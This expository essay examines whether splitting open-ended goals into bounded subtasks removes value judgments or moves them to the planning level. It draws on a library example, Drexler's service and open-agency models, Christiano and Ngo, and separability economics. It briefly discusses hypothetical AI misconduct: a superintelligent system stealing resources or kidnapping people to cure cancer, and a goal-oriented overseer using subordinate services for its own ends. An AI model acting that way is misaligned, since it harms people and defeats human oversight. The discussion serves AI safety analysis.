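# Does splitting an open-ended goal into bounded subtasks remove value judgments or move them?

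## What are open-ended goals, bounded subtasks and value judgments?

Task decomposition means splitting a large piece of work into smaller pieces that different people or programs can do separately. Managers have long done this, and developers of AI agents now do it too. An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that takes many actions towards a goal instead of answering a single question. An agent given a broad goal and a year to pursue it seems to need to understand what its user cares about, because the work will involve choices that no instruction covers. Decomposition might remove that need. If each piece is narrow enough, whoever does it may only have to know what a good result looks like for that piece.

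The objection is that someone still has to choose the subtasks, divide the money and time among them, and decide when the whole goal has been met. Those choices may be where people weigh one good against another. A single example can illustrate all the terms needed to judge this dispute.

### A town and its library

A town asks an AI agent to spend a year and $100,000 making its library serve the town better. The agent can work on the book collection, the opening hours and a children's programme.

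The town is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts. It has given the agent an *open-ended goal*, which is a goal with no fixed end state, time limit or budget that settles when the agent has achieved it. The year and the sum that the town named determine when the agent has to stop, but not whether it has achieved the goal. When the year is over and the money is spent, the library might serve the town much better, slightly better or worse than before.

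Open-ended goals also differ from long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that work over many steps, defines a task as a desired end state with a checkable criterion for completion, and a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to reach that state. Fixing a software bug could take thousands of actions and still be a task in this sense. "Serve the town better" has no checkable criterion, however few steps it takes, so an agent that improves at long tasks does not necessarily learn anything about what the town wants.

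Now suppose somebody splits the goal up:

- buy 1,500 books by the end of June, for at most $40,000
- keep the library open until 8 p.m. on two weekdays from March to December, for at most $35,000
- run forty Saturday sessions for children before Christmas, for at most $25,000

Each of these is a *bounded subtask*, with a stated result, a limited budget and a time limit. A *decomposition* is a particular way of splitting the goal into subtasks, including their order and success criteria. The same goal can be split in many other ways, such as one subtask for teenagers, one for pensioners and one for people who have never visited the building.

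An *executor* is the person or system that carries out one subtask, such as a book buyer or another AI model. At the *planning level*, someone or something chooses the subtasks, divides resources among them and declares the whole project finished. This could be the town council, the library's director or the agent itself. An agent that writes the plan and hands the subtasks to other models is working at the planning level, but the town is still the principal.

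The book buyer needs some guidance about the town's *local preferences*. These are the principal's ranking of the possible results of one subtask, taken by itself. For example, the town might prefer extra copies of books with long waiting lists to a second set of encyclopaedias. A *global tradeoff* is how much of one subtask's result the principal would give up for more of another's, such as how many books the town would forgo for a third late evening each week. The book buyer doesn't need to know this, but whoever budgeted $40,000 for books and $35,000 for opening hours has already roughly answered it, whether or not they realised it.

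A subtask is *separable* if the ranking of its results does not depend on what happens in the other subtasks. Let *a* and *b* be two possible book orders, and let *x* and *y* be two ways everything else could turn out. The ranking of book orders is separable if, whenever the town prefers *a* to *b* given *x*, it also prefers *a* to *b* given *y*, for every choice of *a*, *b*, *x* and *y*. Suppose *a* is mostly picture books and *b* mostly crime novels, while *x* is a year with forty children's sessions and *y* a year with none. The town might well want the picture books in *x* and the crime novels in *y*. In that case it has no single ranking of book orders, and the buyer can't rank the two without knowing how many children's sessions there will be.

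### What a bound looks like in a working system

The view of AI work as a collection of bounded tasks owes a lot to Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler describes advanced AI as a range of services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a client, and holds that services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A glossary entry on the discussion forum LessWrong uses that phrase to define an AI service, which it contrasts with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period. Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. The task ends when the system has translated the text it was given, however much the system knows about the world. He argues from such cases that highly capable systems can do useful work without far-reaching goals of their own.

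Drexler also counts consulting users about their preferences, selecting systems and supplying them with resources as bounded tasks. That seems right, but it means that a bounded task can still require value judgments. For example, a council meeting to divide $100,000 can have a fixed agenda and end within the hour, yet consist entirely of value judgments.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, give the idea of a bound a formal shape. They open with an incident from late 2025, in which two agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The system had no budget limit and no stop condition. An Agent Contract therefore specifies the inputs, the required output, the agent's permitted skills, its resource limits, its duration, its success criteria and the conditions that end the work whether or not it has succeeded. The contract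 counts as fulfilled when

Σ *wᵢ* · 1[*φᵢ*] ≥ *θ*

where each *φᵢ* is a measurable condition, 1[*φᵢ*] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, *wᵢ* is the condition's weight, and *θ* is the pass mark.

The children's programme could be scored with a weight of 0.5 for holding all forty sessions, 0.3 for an average attendance of fifteen and 0.2 for good ratings from parents, with a pass mark of 0.75. Forty well-attended sessions that parents find mediocre would then score 0.8 and pass, while forty poorly attended sessions that a few families love would score 0.7 and fail. Swapping the weights on attendance and ratings would reverse both results. An executor can apply the formula mechanically, but somebody has to choose the numbers. Similarly, Ye and Tan's rule that subtask budgets may not add up to more than the parent budget stops the library's executors from overspending, but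 somebody still has to choose the split. The rule permits $40,000, $35,000 and $25,000, as well as $90,000 for books and $5,000 for each of the other two subtasks.

*ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a bound in use. It describes an agent that uses two models to operate apps on an Android phone. GPT-6.1 Sol, a large model that processes images and text, plans the work. GPT-6 Luna, which is faster and much cheaper, chooses the individual taps and swipes. Zhang calls the arrangement between them the Delegation Contract.

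Sol first turns the user's instruction into an ordered list of subgoals. Each has a local objective, a completion condition, such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed", and any text the subgoal requires (for an expense form, the amount 307.01). At every step, Luna receives the current screen and a list of possible actions. It returns one of those actions, DONE to signal that the completion condition holds, or BREAK to signal that it cannot reliably continue. The surrounding program checks a DONE signal before accepting it, for instance by confirming that the required values are in their fields, and then starts the next subgoal without calling Sol again.

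Control goes back to Sol after a BREAK. It also goes back when the program detects repeated screens, a lack of progress or a blocked target, or when Luna has taken 12 actions without interruption. When Luna reaches that limit, the subgoal stays open, and Sol examines what happened and can revise the instructions and delegate again. After the last subgoal, in a step called Review, Sol compares the state of the phone with the user's original instruction and adds subgoals if something is missing.

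The planning prompt instructs Sol never to give Luna subgoals that involve reading, checking, comparing, counting or remembering. Zhang tested the system on AndroidWorld, a benchmark with 116 kinds of phone task. Under generous time and action limits, the system completed 96.3% of the tasks. When Luna received the whole instruction as a single subgoal, with no calls to Sol, the success rate fell to 16.7%.

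Removing only the Review step brought success down to 74.4%. Some of that drop comes from tasks that ask a question, where Review is normally the point at which the system submits its answer. So Zhang also looked at 254 runs without a question to answer, in which the version without Review had stopped because its plan was used up. That version had got 196 of them right, while the full system got 251. In more than a fifth of these runs, then, every planned subgoal was complete and the user's task was not. (Review can order further work as well as check, so the improvement reflects both.)

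These results are about competence and involve few value judgments. Whether the phone shows a saved expense of 307.01 is a matter of fact. ScopeAct is good evidence that a narrow executor can work without the full context as long as something else has it. But the library goal, unlike a phone task, has no end state that Sol can check.

### A test for value judgments

A *value judgment* is a choice on which two principals who agree on all the facts could reasonably differ without either being mistaken.

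Two towns have identical libraries, each with $5,000 unspent in September. The money will buy either eight more children's sessions or a third late evening every week until Christmas. Both towns accept the same forecasts of who would come. One picks the sessions because it cares most about early reading. The other picks the late evening because people who work all day have so far got little from the library. Neither town has a number wrong, and more data wouldn't make them agree, so the choice passes the test for a value judgment.

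Suppose two suppliers offer the same 300 titles in the same editions, with the same delivery date and terms, one for $4,200 and the other for $4,600. If two towns disagree about which is cheaper, one of them has misread a quote, so the choice fails the test. Now suppose the more expensive supplier is a local bookshop, and the question is whom to buy from. Two sensible towns could differ on whether supporting a local shop is worth the extra $400.

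A heated dispute isn't necessarily about values. Councillors could argue all year about whether a late evening would attract thirty visitors or five, but a trial month would largely settle it. What to do before the trial is less clearly a factual question, since two towns that agree on the odds can still differ on how much risk to take with public money. A choice can also pass the test without being important, as the colour of the poster for the children's programme does.

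In this test, "agree on all the facts" means agreeing on things like prices, attendance and opening times, but not necessarily on what matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes a debate over what it means for moral convictions to be opposed, and whether the opposition is a conflict between beliefs or a clash between attitudes. If moral convictions are beliefs about moral facts, the two towns may disagree about a fact, namely which use of the money is better. The test works on either view because its definition of "facts" leaves that question out.

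*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, draws a similar distinction. It lists "subjectivity" as one characteristic of a task, meaning how far the task's success criteria are a matter of preference rather than objective fact. Designing a compelling logo is highly subjective, so it typically needs a person to specify what counts as good and give repeated feedback, whereas an objective task can have a strict pass-or-fail contract. The framework places whole tasks on a scale, but most tasks mix fact and preference, so the two-principals test is more useful here because it applies to single choices. For example, whether the logo fits on the library's sign is a matter of fact, but whether it is compelling is a matter of preference.

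### Removing, reducing and moving

Three decisions belong to the planning level: choosing the subtasks (with their order and success criteria), dividing resources among them, and declaring the goal met. In ScopeAct, Sol chooses the subgoals and declares the task finished, but there is little to decide about dividing effort because every stretch of work has the same 12-action limit. In the library, all three decisions are open, and the test for value judgments applies to each.

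People who say that decomposition "takes care of" value judgments could mean that it *removes* them, so that once the split is in place nobody makes a choice that passes the test. They could mean that it *reduces their number*, so that fewer such choices remain. Or they could mean that it *moves* them, so that somebody else makes the choices the agent would have made.

These claims are easy to confuse because the same observation fits all of them. If the book buyer is given a ranked list of titles and $40,000, the buyer may well make no value judgments. That could be because the judgments have vanished, or because the council made all of them in January, when it drew up the list and set the sum. To tell the two cases apart, one has to trace the choices back to the planning level, because the buyer's behavior is the same in both.

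A split can also reduce the number of value judgments and move them at the same time. Without a split, the agent might weigh books against children's sessions at each of two hundred purchases. If the council divides the money between them in January, it makes one judgment in place of the agent's two hundred. This is not clearly an improvement, because that one judgment affects every purchase and the council has to make it before anyone knows how the year will go.

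For AI, the answer affects how much of a principal's values a delegated agent has to know. If decomposition removed value judgments, an agent could run the library project for a year on local preferences alone, and its developers could skip the hard problem of conveying what the town cares about. If the judgments move to people, the agent doesn't need to know the global tradeoffs, but people need the time and information to settle them. If the judgments move to an AI system that does the planning, that system needs to know the tradeoffs, and only the agents carrying out its subtasks don't. This last shift can happen without anyone choosing it, because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, an agent that receives a coarse request may have to break it down further itself. They add that an agent with full autonomy over its subgoals would, in the limit, need to be trusted with moral decisions,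 and they find present agents severely lacking in that capacity. This difficulty is separate from the principal-agent problem in economics, where the agent's motives conflict with the principal's. Even a perfectly loyal agent could spend the $100,000 badly because it didn't know how many books the town would give up for another late evening.

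## Why might bounded subtasks need only local preferences?

The hope for decomposition is that the agent never has to learn how many books the town would give up for another late evening, because no piece of its work depends on the answer. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. People and AI systems can pursue any open-ended goal through bounded subtasks.
2. Success in each subtask depends only on the principal's local preferences.
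3. AI systems can learn those preferences, or ask about them, cheaply.
4. So no AI system needs a model of the principal's values as a whole.

In the library, the book buyer can learn what the town prefers from the waiting lists. Whoever runs the children's programme can ask twenty parents and learn that they prefer Saturday mornings to afternoons. Getting this information takes little effort, and neither executor has to judge how much the town cares about early reading compared with the convenience of people who work all day.

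The argument combines ideas from several authors. Drexler defends premise 1 at length and offers some support for the other two. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues for premises 2 and 3, though with some doubts. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argues against premise 1.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which concern subtasks that somebody has already chosen. Premises 1 to 3 give no reason to think that an AI system that chooses the subtasks would also need only local preferences. The argument needs an extra premise, either that planning consists of subtasks that themselves need only local preferences, or that people do the planning and no AI system has to.

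### Learning what someone is trying to do

*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (Christiano, 2015) describes a spectrum of AI systems that learn what a person wants and help them get it. At the ambitious end, the system learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to carry on with their goals after their death. Over months and years, it might pursue radically different subgoals from the ones the person would have picked, because it judged that these served the person's real goals better.

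At the narrow end, the system learns the person's current subgoals and instrumental values (things they want as a means to something else). For example, it learns that the person wants to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a particular bug without introducing new problems. It may correct mistakes, but only ones the person would recognise as mistakes.

Christiano thinks the ambitious version is hard because people are uncertain and often inconsistent about the questions it has to answer, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. In many of these cases, he doubts that any single thing counts as "what I want". The system would also have to extend people's preferences to situations nobody has faced, including choices about how many people should exist and which kinds of creatures matter. He finds it unclear how anyone would solve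 this even with unlimited computing power. The narrow version has to meet a much lower standard, because where someone's preferences are vague or contradictory, the system only has to do as well as a human would and make changes that people would reliably regard as improvements.

A bounded subtask may need only local preferences, which are easier to learn and correct than long-term ones. An assistant can learn most of what it needs to know about an appointment on Tuesday from a calendar and one question, and if it gets something wrong, the person will probably know by Wednesday. A mistake about what someone wants from the next thirty years could go unnoticed for most of that time.

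It supports premise 2 less well, because in both examples the planning is over before the assistant starts. The person with the appointment has already decided to spend an hour on the meeting instead of the bug. A narrow learner takes such decisions as given. In the library, it could work out that the children's librarian is trying to fill the Saturday sessions without turning any toddlers away, and help her do it, but it wouldn't ask whether the town should run them at all. That would be fine if the town had already decided, but it asked the agent to make the library serve it better and left that question open.

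Christiano himself says it's unclear whether anything short of the ambitious version can solve the problem people ultimately care about. A clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. They will also want AI systems to do things in ways no human would have thought of, which requires far more than fixing errors that anyone can spot. Even so, he thinks the narrow approach gets further than it first appears, for three reasons.

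One reason is that some instrumental goals are clear and robust. People want to stay in effective control of the AI systems they deploy, to acquire resources and influence, and to understand the world and their own wishes better. An AI system might learn such goals reliably and pursue them as ingeniously as it can, without necessarily putting its user at a serious disadvantage against competitors. It would need to understand concepts like "meaningful control" well, but it wouldn't have to guess at cases where people's intuitions conflict, and it could keep asking its users as circumstances changed. This works well for someone who can put off deciding what the resources are for, but the town can't do that for long. An agent that kept the $100,000 in the bank would serve the instrumental goal by preserving every option, but the town would still have no new books.

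AI systems could also help people deliberate. A system that can't infer what someone wants in the distant future might still understand them well enough to notice mistakes in their reasoning. Christiano presumes that such mistakes conflict with the person's own short-term objectives, so a system could catch them without directly understanding the person's big-picture values. Suppose the council is dividing the library budget, and one councillor counts the same forty families as new visitors under both the late evenings and the children's programme. An assistant can point out the double counting without judging which of the two matters more. Christiano would combine such corrections with plenty of time, a large community of advisors and automated tools. An outcome's value could even be defined as how valuable the person would judge it to be after extensive deliberation of this kind.

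In this scheme the council still weighs the options, with better help. But Christiano also allows the deliberation to be hypothetical. In that case, an AI system has to predict how the council would weigh books against late evenings after deliberating, and that prediction is very close to a model of the town's global tradeoffs.

His remaining reason is bootstrapping. People who work with AI assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans. If so, the assistants may only need to help them with their short-term goals. The council could choose a sequence of narrow requests, such as a survey in January, costed options in February and a trial evening in March, and by April have a much better plan than it could have written alone.

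Bootstrapping is the most direct answer to Christiano's own doubt, because it could lead to plans that no unaided human would make, and no system would have to know the person's deepest values. It does require the council to recognise good options, which may get harder as the options become more sophisticated. Christiano's conclusion is therefore more modest than step 4. He expects effective narrow value learning to significantly simplify the problem of controlling AI, even for systems far more capable than humans, but adds that the relationship is not yet well understood.

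### Medical research without a definition of welfare

Drexler tests this hope on curing cancer, a much larger goal than an appointment. He starts from a worry raised by Soares, another AI safety researcher. If a superintelligent system were told to cure cancer without harming the patient, those instructions wouldn't rule out stealing resources, building robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere or kidnapping people for experiments. It seems the system would need to know nearly everything people care about before anyone could safely give it the job.

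Drexler replies that nobody would develop medical AI this way. Even a single diagnostic test typically draws on many distinct kinds of competence, and he finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task for one generic system to learn. Different systems would do different jobs, alongside people and institutions. He lists the roles under four headings:

| Area | Roles |
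|---|---|
| Scientific research | Developing techniques; implementing experiments; modelling biological systems |
| Research direction | Resource allocation; project management; competitors and reviewers |
| Clinical practice | Patients; physicians; health service providers |
| Oversight | Citizens' groups; regulatory agencies; legislatures |

The tasks under scientific research fit premise 2 well. A system can model how a tumour grows without knowing whether its users would rather spend money on childhood leukaemia or on breast cancer. Somebody still has to make that choice, which in Drexler's list belongs to resource allocation, a separate task under research direction. He writes that project management and resource allocation require assessing competing proposals by their costs and benefits to human beings as well as their technical merits. Dividing a research budget between a disease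 that kills a few children and one that shortens the lives of many old people is a value judgment by the two-principals test, because two funders could agree on every survival statistic and still divide it differently.

Oversight is separate too. Drexler says that resource investments, experiments on living organisms and clinical applications need strong human oversight, and he writes, "Human oversight is not optional (it is part of the task)". AI systems would support the overseers. They could describe research proposals in terms of the expected consequences for people, and models that predict human concerns could direct limited attention to the proposals that most need it. He also expects AI to be able to automate a full range of managerial and technical tasks, so it's somewhat unclear how much of the allocation people would do themselves rather than only supervise.

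None of the twelve roles involves declaring the goal met. Regulators can approve a particular drug, but nobody has the job of announcing that medical research is finished.

Drexler argues convincingly that automating biomedical research "does not require defining human welfare". A legislature that moves money from roads to cancer research weighs one kind of welfare against another without defining welfare, and no machine needs a definition either. But people or institutions in several of the roles Drexler describes would still have to weigh welfare. He concludes that a task-focused approach leaves value-alignment problems "bounded and mitigated", not that it removes them.

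Drexler is more optimistic about premise 3. Systems can learn to translate well without a formal specification of a good translation, and he thinks the same may be true of many other tasks. For design work, he would give AI systems predictive models of human approval and disapproval, which developers could train on text, video and crowd-sourced challenges. These models would supply starting assumptions, so that a design system would address common concerns, include features people usually like and drop options with predictable, very unwelcome side effects. The system would then ask the client questions and explain the options.

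A planner with such assumptions wouldn't need to be told that a room for toddlers should have a toilet nearby. It could ask only about things that vary between towns, such as a preference for mornings or afternoons, so it would need few questions. But a general model of approval helps least with value judgments, because reasonable towns differ on them, and what people usually want may not be what this town wants.

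### Who chooses among the plans

Drexler later developed this arrangement into what he calls the open agency model. He contrasts it with a unitary agent, a single system that has its own goals, makes internal plans that people may be unable to read, and carries them out. In an open agency, people prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models write a variety of plans. Independent critics compare the plans and help with the selection. Task-focused agents then act in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while separate monitors evaluate the results and guide revisions.

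For the library, several models might each write a plan for the year. One critic flags that the late evenings clash with the cleaning contract, and another flags that a plan offers nothing to pensioners. Most of the plans are discarded, and the remaining one is split into bounded subtasks. The monitors report in June if hardly anyone is coming on Thursday nights.

Drexler thinks this model fits best where a project needs many skills coordinated over time, such as building a factory or developing a drug. A single agent may be fine for driving a car. He also applies the model to travel planning, where AI systems propose options and advise on them, and the bounded task is making the reservations.

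Drexler doesn't specify in that essay who makes the final selection, but he does in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his January 2026 summary of two years of his essays. Competing AI models write the plans, but choosing among the plans "is a task for humans", with advice from AI systems that identify problems and clarify tradeoffs. Specialised systems then carry out the bounded tasks, and assessing the results can lead people to revise their ends as well as their means. He compares this with the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, in which no single person understood everything.

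The hope behind splitting a goal into bounded subtasks has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a fine enough split removes value judgments altogether. In the weak version, those who carry out the subtasks don't have to make value judgments, but somebody at the planning level still does.

Drexler holds the weak version. He keeps resource allocation and oversight as separate tasks, and he wants AI advisers to clarify tradeoffs for the people who choose, which would be pointless if no tradeoffs were left. Step 4 can still be true in his scheme, but only because people make the global tradeoffs.

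Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep the choice among plans for themselves. He also has a suggestion for how the plan-writing systems could do without the town's tradeoffs. In his 2019 report he proposes that they apply Pareto criteria, which means dropping a plan only if some other plan is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose three plans cost the same:

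- Plan A has 1,500 books, two late evenings a week and forty children's sessions.
- Plan B has 1,500 books, two late evenings and thirty-five sessions.
- Plan C has 850 books, three late evenings and forty sessions.

A system can drop Plan B knowing only that the town wants more of each thing. Neither Plan A nor Plan C is better than the other in every respect, so both go to the council.

This keeps a lot of value judgment out of the plan-writing, though probably not all. Somebody has to decide which respects count when comparing plans. The comparison may also leave hundreds of ways to divide the $100,000, and the council will read perhaps five of them. Choosing those five requires some idea of what the town would find worth considering.

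### Can every goal be split?

Premise 1 relies on a very broad notion of a task. In his summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah explains that nearly everything people do counts as a task, including creating a new AI service. When no existing service can do a task, a service-creating service can train a new system or combine several old ones. Together, the services can then do anything, even though each one is narrow. If residents ask for a homework club in May, the town can order a service to run one.

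Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times and set out his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He is sympathetic to the prediction that AI services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system, but he argues that many complex tasks don't divide easily. His example is writing the comments themselves, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He can't see how several services would share the work of understanding an idea, or how a service that did all the understanding would interact with one that wrote the essay.

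A good librarian similarly develops a sense of the town through hundreds of conversations, and it affects which books she orders, how she runs a session and when she thinks the building should be open. Three executors with separate budgets might each develop part of this sense.

A defender of premise 1 could reply that the pieces don't have to be small. "Write comments on this report by Saturday" is a bounded task, and one service could do all of it. But this makes premise 2 harder to believe, because whoever writes the whole essay also decides which of Drexler's claims deserve the space. The town could also give one executor $100,000 and a year to deliver a reorganised library with a final report. That subtask would have a budget, a deadline and a stated result, but the executor would still have to make every global tradeoff. Finer splits let executors rely more on local preferences, but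 they also make it more likely that something important is left out of every subtask. Ngo sums up his own objections with a similar dilemma, in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Competition is central to Ngo's case. He accepts AI systems made of modules but objects to the requirement that humans specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how the modules connect. He saw end-to-end training, in which a system learns a whole task without human-designed stages, outperforming other approaches even on the relatively simple tasks of 2019. He thinks this is because people don't understand the best cognitive structures well enough to design them. But Drexler can't drop the requirement, because each lobe of the human brain would then count as a "service", and calling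 it one wouldn't make the brain any safer.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler reports that multi-component AI systems have become dominant and that coordinating them has become central. This is some evidence that splits designed by people can compete. But these splits are often between large models, and training still determines what happens inside each one. In ScopeAct, for example, Zhang designed how Sol and Luna divide the work, but not how either model works internally.

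Ngo also points out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it would probably be more efficient to build one system that has them all and learns new tasks quickly. Such a system would no longer look like a collection of services. Drexler answers this in his essay on open agencies, where he warns against confusing roles with the systems that fill them: "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Large and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles.

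Drexler's 2019 report described a model he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In a 2023 forum discussion, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, participants disagreed about whether events had supported it. One thought GPT-4 was already closer to a single unified agent than a reader of the report would have expected, because its copies were identical, with the same memories and largely the same values, and there were three big labs with three big models instead of a world of modular services. Another agreed that GPT-4 was highly general and not very modular, but pointed out that it didn't plot or coordinate with its copies to achieve long-term goals. He considered it "just a bounded service", as Drexler had described.

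Drexler and Ngo were partly talking about different things, since a system can be general in what it can do and still have a bounded job. Drexler's answer requires only that the jobs be bounded, so premise 1 survives the objection about shared faculties. But a large general model has probably learned a good deal about human values in training, and it could form a view on late evenings without being asked. If such a model buys the library's books on local preferences alone, it does so because it stays within its role, and no longer because it is too narrow to do anything else.

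Ngo's remaining objection is about planning. Something has to combine these services when a new task comes along, and he thinks this takes a broad understanding of the world. He accepts that developers can train many services to be bounded and short-sighted, but he is much less sure they can do so for an overseer that allocates other services on a large scale, because it would have to carry out and monitor complex plans over arbitrarily long periods. If the overseer were goal-oriented, it could use the services to fulfil its own goals. Ngo doesn't report an answer from Drexler. He guesses that Drexler would describe the overseer as a further set of bounded services, and says the real disagreement would then be about how well such a set could compete.

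Suppose a town library divides its budget planning among several services. One forecasts attendance, another works out what each option costs, and another checks that the budget adds up. None of them needs to know much about what the town cares about. Someone then has to choose between buying 650 more books and staying open late on a third evening. Even if that choice were split further, with one service assessing the value of the books and another the value of the late evening, the town would still need someone to compare the two.

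## When are local preferences enough to do a subtask well?

Economists have studied a similar question about households. A family divides its income between food, clothing and other categories, and then one person buys the food. Under some conditions, that person can shop well without knowing anything about the family's clothes. The same conditions determine whether the library's book buyer can rely on local preferences alone.

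### Weak separability

Let *x* be everything the library project produces, and let *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃* be the results of its three subtasks: the books, the opening hours and the children's sessions. Let *U*(*x*) be a number that is higher the more the town likes the overall result. With *n* subtasks, the town's preferences are *weakly separable* if there are functions *F* and *u₁*, …, *uₙ* such that

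*U*(*x*) = *F*(*u₁*(*x₁*), …, *uₙ*(*xₙ*))

Each *uᵢ* scores the possible results of one subtask, so it represents the town's local preferences. For example, *u₁* gives the better of two book orders a higher score without using any information about opening hours. *F* combines the scores into an overall score for the project. It represents the global tradeoffs because it determines how far the books score could fall before a given improvement in opening hours was no longer worth it. *F* must also be strictly increasing in every score, so the town is better off if one score rises and the others stay the same.

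The formula holds exactly when every subtask is separable, meaning that the ranking of its results never depends on what happens elsewhere. Bergstrom proves this equivalence for a single group of goods in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*. Suppose the formula holds and the town prefers book order *a* to book order *b* in a year with forty children's sessions. Then *u₁*(*a*) must be higher than *u₁*(*b*), so the town also prefers *a* in a year with no sessions.

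To prove the converse, Bergstrom holds everything outside the group at an arbitrary level and uses the overall score at that level as the local score. This works because the group's options rank the same at every other level. The proof also suggests how an executor could learn local preferences. The executor could describe one version of the rest of the library, ask the town to rank book orders given that version, and use that ranking whatever happens to the rest.

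Bergstrom also gives an example where this would go wrong. A commuter with ten gallons of petrol would rather have a car than a bicycle, but without petrol she would rather have the bicycle. Someone who asked her only about the first case could easily buy her the wrong vehicle.

### What the executor and the budget-setter need to know

Suppose the town's preferences are weakly separable and the book buyer has $40,000. The buyer can then ignore the rest of the project, for the following reasons:

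1. The scores for opening hours and children's sessions don't depend on which books the buyer orders.
2. *F* rises whenever the books score rises and the other scores stay the same.
3. So, of all the orders that cost at most $40,000, the one with the highest *u₁* is also the best for the project as a whole.

The buyer needs to know *u₁*, the prices of books and the size of the budget, but not *F*, *u₂* or *u₃*.

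Step 1 relies on the assumption, which Bergstrom states in a footnote, that the possible choices in one group don't depend on the choices in another. Suppose a large book order would fill the only room where the children's sessions could take place. The town's ranking of book orders might be separable, but the buyer could still prevent the sessions by placing the order. Fixed budgets prevent this kind of interference over money, but rooms and staff time can cause it too, so somebody has to divide those up in advance as well.

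The person who sets the budgets needs to know much more. Let *vᵢ*(*bᵢ*) be the highest score that subtask *i* can reach with a budget of *bᵢ*. The budget-setter must choose *b₁*, *b₂* and *b₃*, totaling at most $100,000, to maximize *F*(*v₁*(*b₁*), *v₂*(*b₂*), *v₃*(*b₃*)). That requires knowing *F* and the highest score each subtask could reach at different budgets.

The executor learns little about *F*. Suppose two towns each have $60,000 to divide between books and children's sessions. They agree on all the facts and have the same local preferences about which books and which sessions are good, so they differ only in *F*. In both towns, each score is proportional to the money spent. The first town's *F* multiplies the two scores, so its best split is $30,000 each. The second town cares more about books, and its *F* multiplies the square of the books score by the sessions score, so its best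 split is $40,000 for books and $20,000 for sessions. A book buyer given $30,000 would still place the same order in both towns.

### Spending a budget and setting it

Strotz (1957), in *The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree*, described preferences of this shape as a tree whose branches are categories such as food and clothing. A household with such preferences could first divide its spending among the branches and then decide independently how to spend each branch's share. Strotz also constructed a price index for each branch, so that the household could make the first decision using one price for food instead of the price of every item. Gorman (1959), in *Separable Utility and Aggregation*, worked out when this procedure is legitimate.

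Strotz's description contains several questions. *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975) credits the economist Lawrence Lau with noticing that the earlier literature had confused them. One is whether the household can decentralise its spending, meaning that whoever manages a branch can spend its budget in the best way while knowing only that budget and the prices within the branch. Weak separability is necessary and sufficient for this. If it fails, the manager will need outside information at some prices and budgets.

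A separate question is whether the top level can work from summary prices, meaning that it can divide the budget correctly if it knows only the total and one price index for each branch. Given weak separability, Gorman showed that this requires one of two further conditions:

- Every branch is *homothetic*, which means that a larger budget buys more of everything in the same proportions. The highest score a branch can reach is then, on a suitable scale, its budget divided by its price index.
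- *U* is a sum of branch scores, and the highest score each branch can reach has the form *Ψᵢ*(*bᵢ*/*Πᵢ*) + *Aᵢ*. Here *Πᵢ* is the branch's price index, *Ψᵢ* is an increasing function, and *Aᵢ* depends on prices but not on the budget. The top level can ignore *Aᵢ*, because moving money between branches doesn't change it.

Book buying is probably not homothetic. A library with $4,000 might buy only popular novels, while one with $40,000 would add local history and large-print editions. In a comment published with Blackorby and colleagues' paper, the economist Louis Phlips wrote that "we all know that no branches are homothetic". So an executor can ignore the rest of the project under weaker conditions than a planner needs to ignore the details of the subtasks. Kannai, Selden and Wei (2013) stress in *Myopic Separability* that even the correct budget for a separable group generally depends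 on prices outside it.

Handing over part of the planning is also harder than handing over a subtask. Suppose the council fixes the budget for children's sessions and asks a deputy to divide the other $75,000 between books and opening hours. The deputy can ignore the sessions only if they don't affect the tradeoff between books and hours. Weak separability doesn't guarantee this. It means that the ranking of book orders doesn't depend on the sessions, but a town with a large children's programme might still give up more late evenings for a better collection than a town without one.

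If the council wants to hand over any group of subtasks like this, its preferences must meet a stricter condition. When three or more subtasks matter, it must be possible to write *U* as a sum, *u₁*(*x₁*) + … + *uₙ*(*xₙ*), a result Bergstrom attributes to Gérard Debreu. Phlips reported in 1975 that tests of this additive form on consumer data had always rejected it. He guessed that weak separability might still be acceptable as a working assumption.

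### When the best session time depends on the opening hours

The library's own subtasks can easily fail the condition. Suppose the library can open either during the day or in the evening, and the children's sessions can start at 4 p.m. or 7 p.m. The town values the four combinations as follows:

| | Sessions at 4 p.m. | Sessions at 7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| **Day opening** | 10 | 0 |
| **Evening opening** | 0 | 8 |

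With day opening, 4 p.m. is better than 7 p.m. by 10 to 0, but with evening opening, 7 p.m. is better by 8 to 0. A local score for session times would have to rank 4 p.m. both above and below 7 p.m., so no such score exists.

The two choices could instead go to two executors who don't talk to each other. The one in charge of sessions asks some parents, who say small children are at their best in the afternoon, and picks 4 p.m. The one in charge of opening hours hears from people who can't visit during the day and picks the evening. The result is worth 0, even though both listened carefully to the people they asked.

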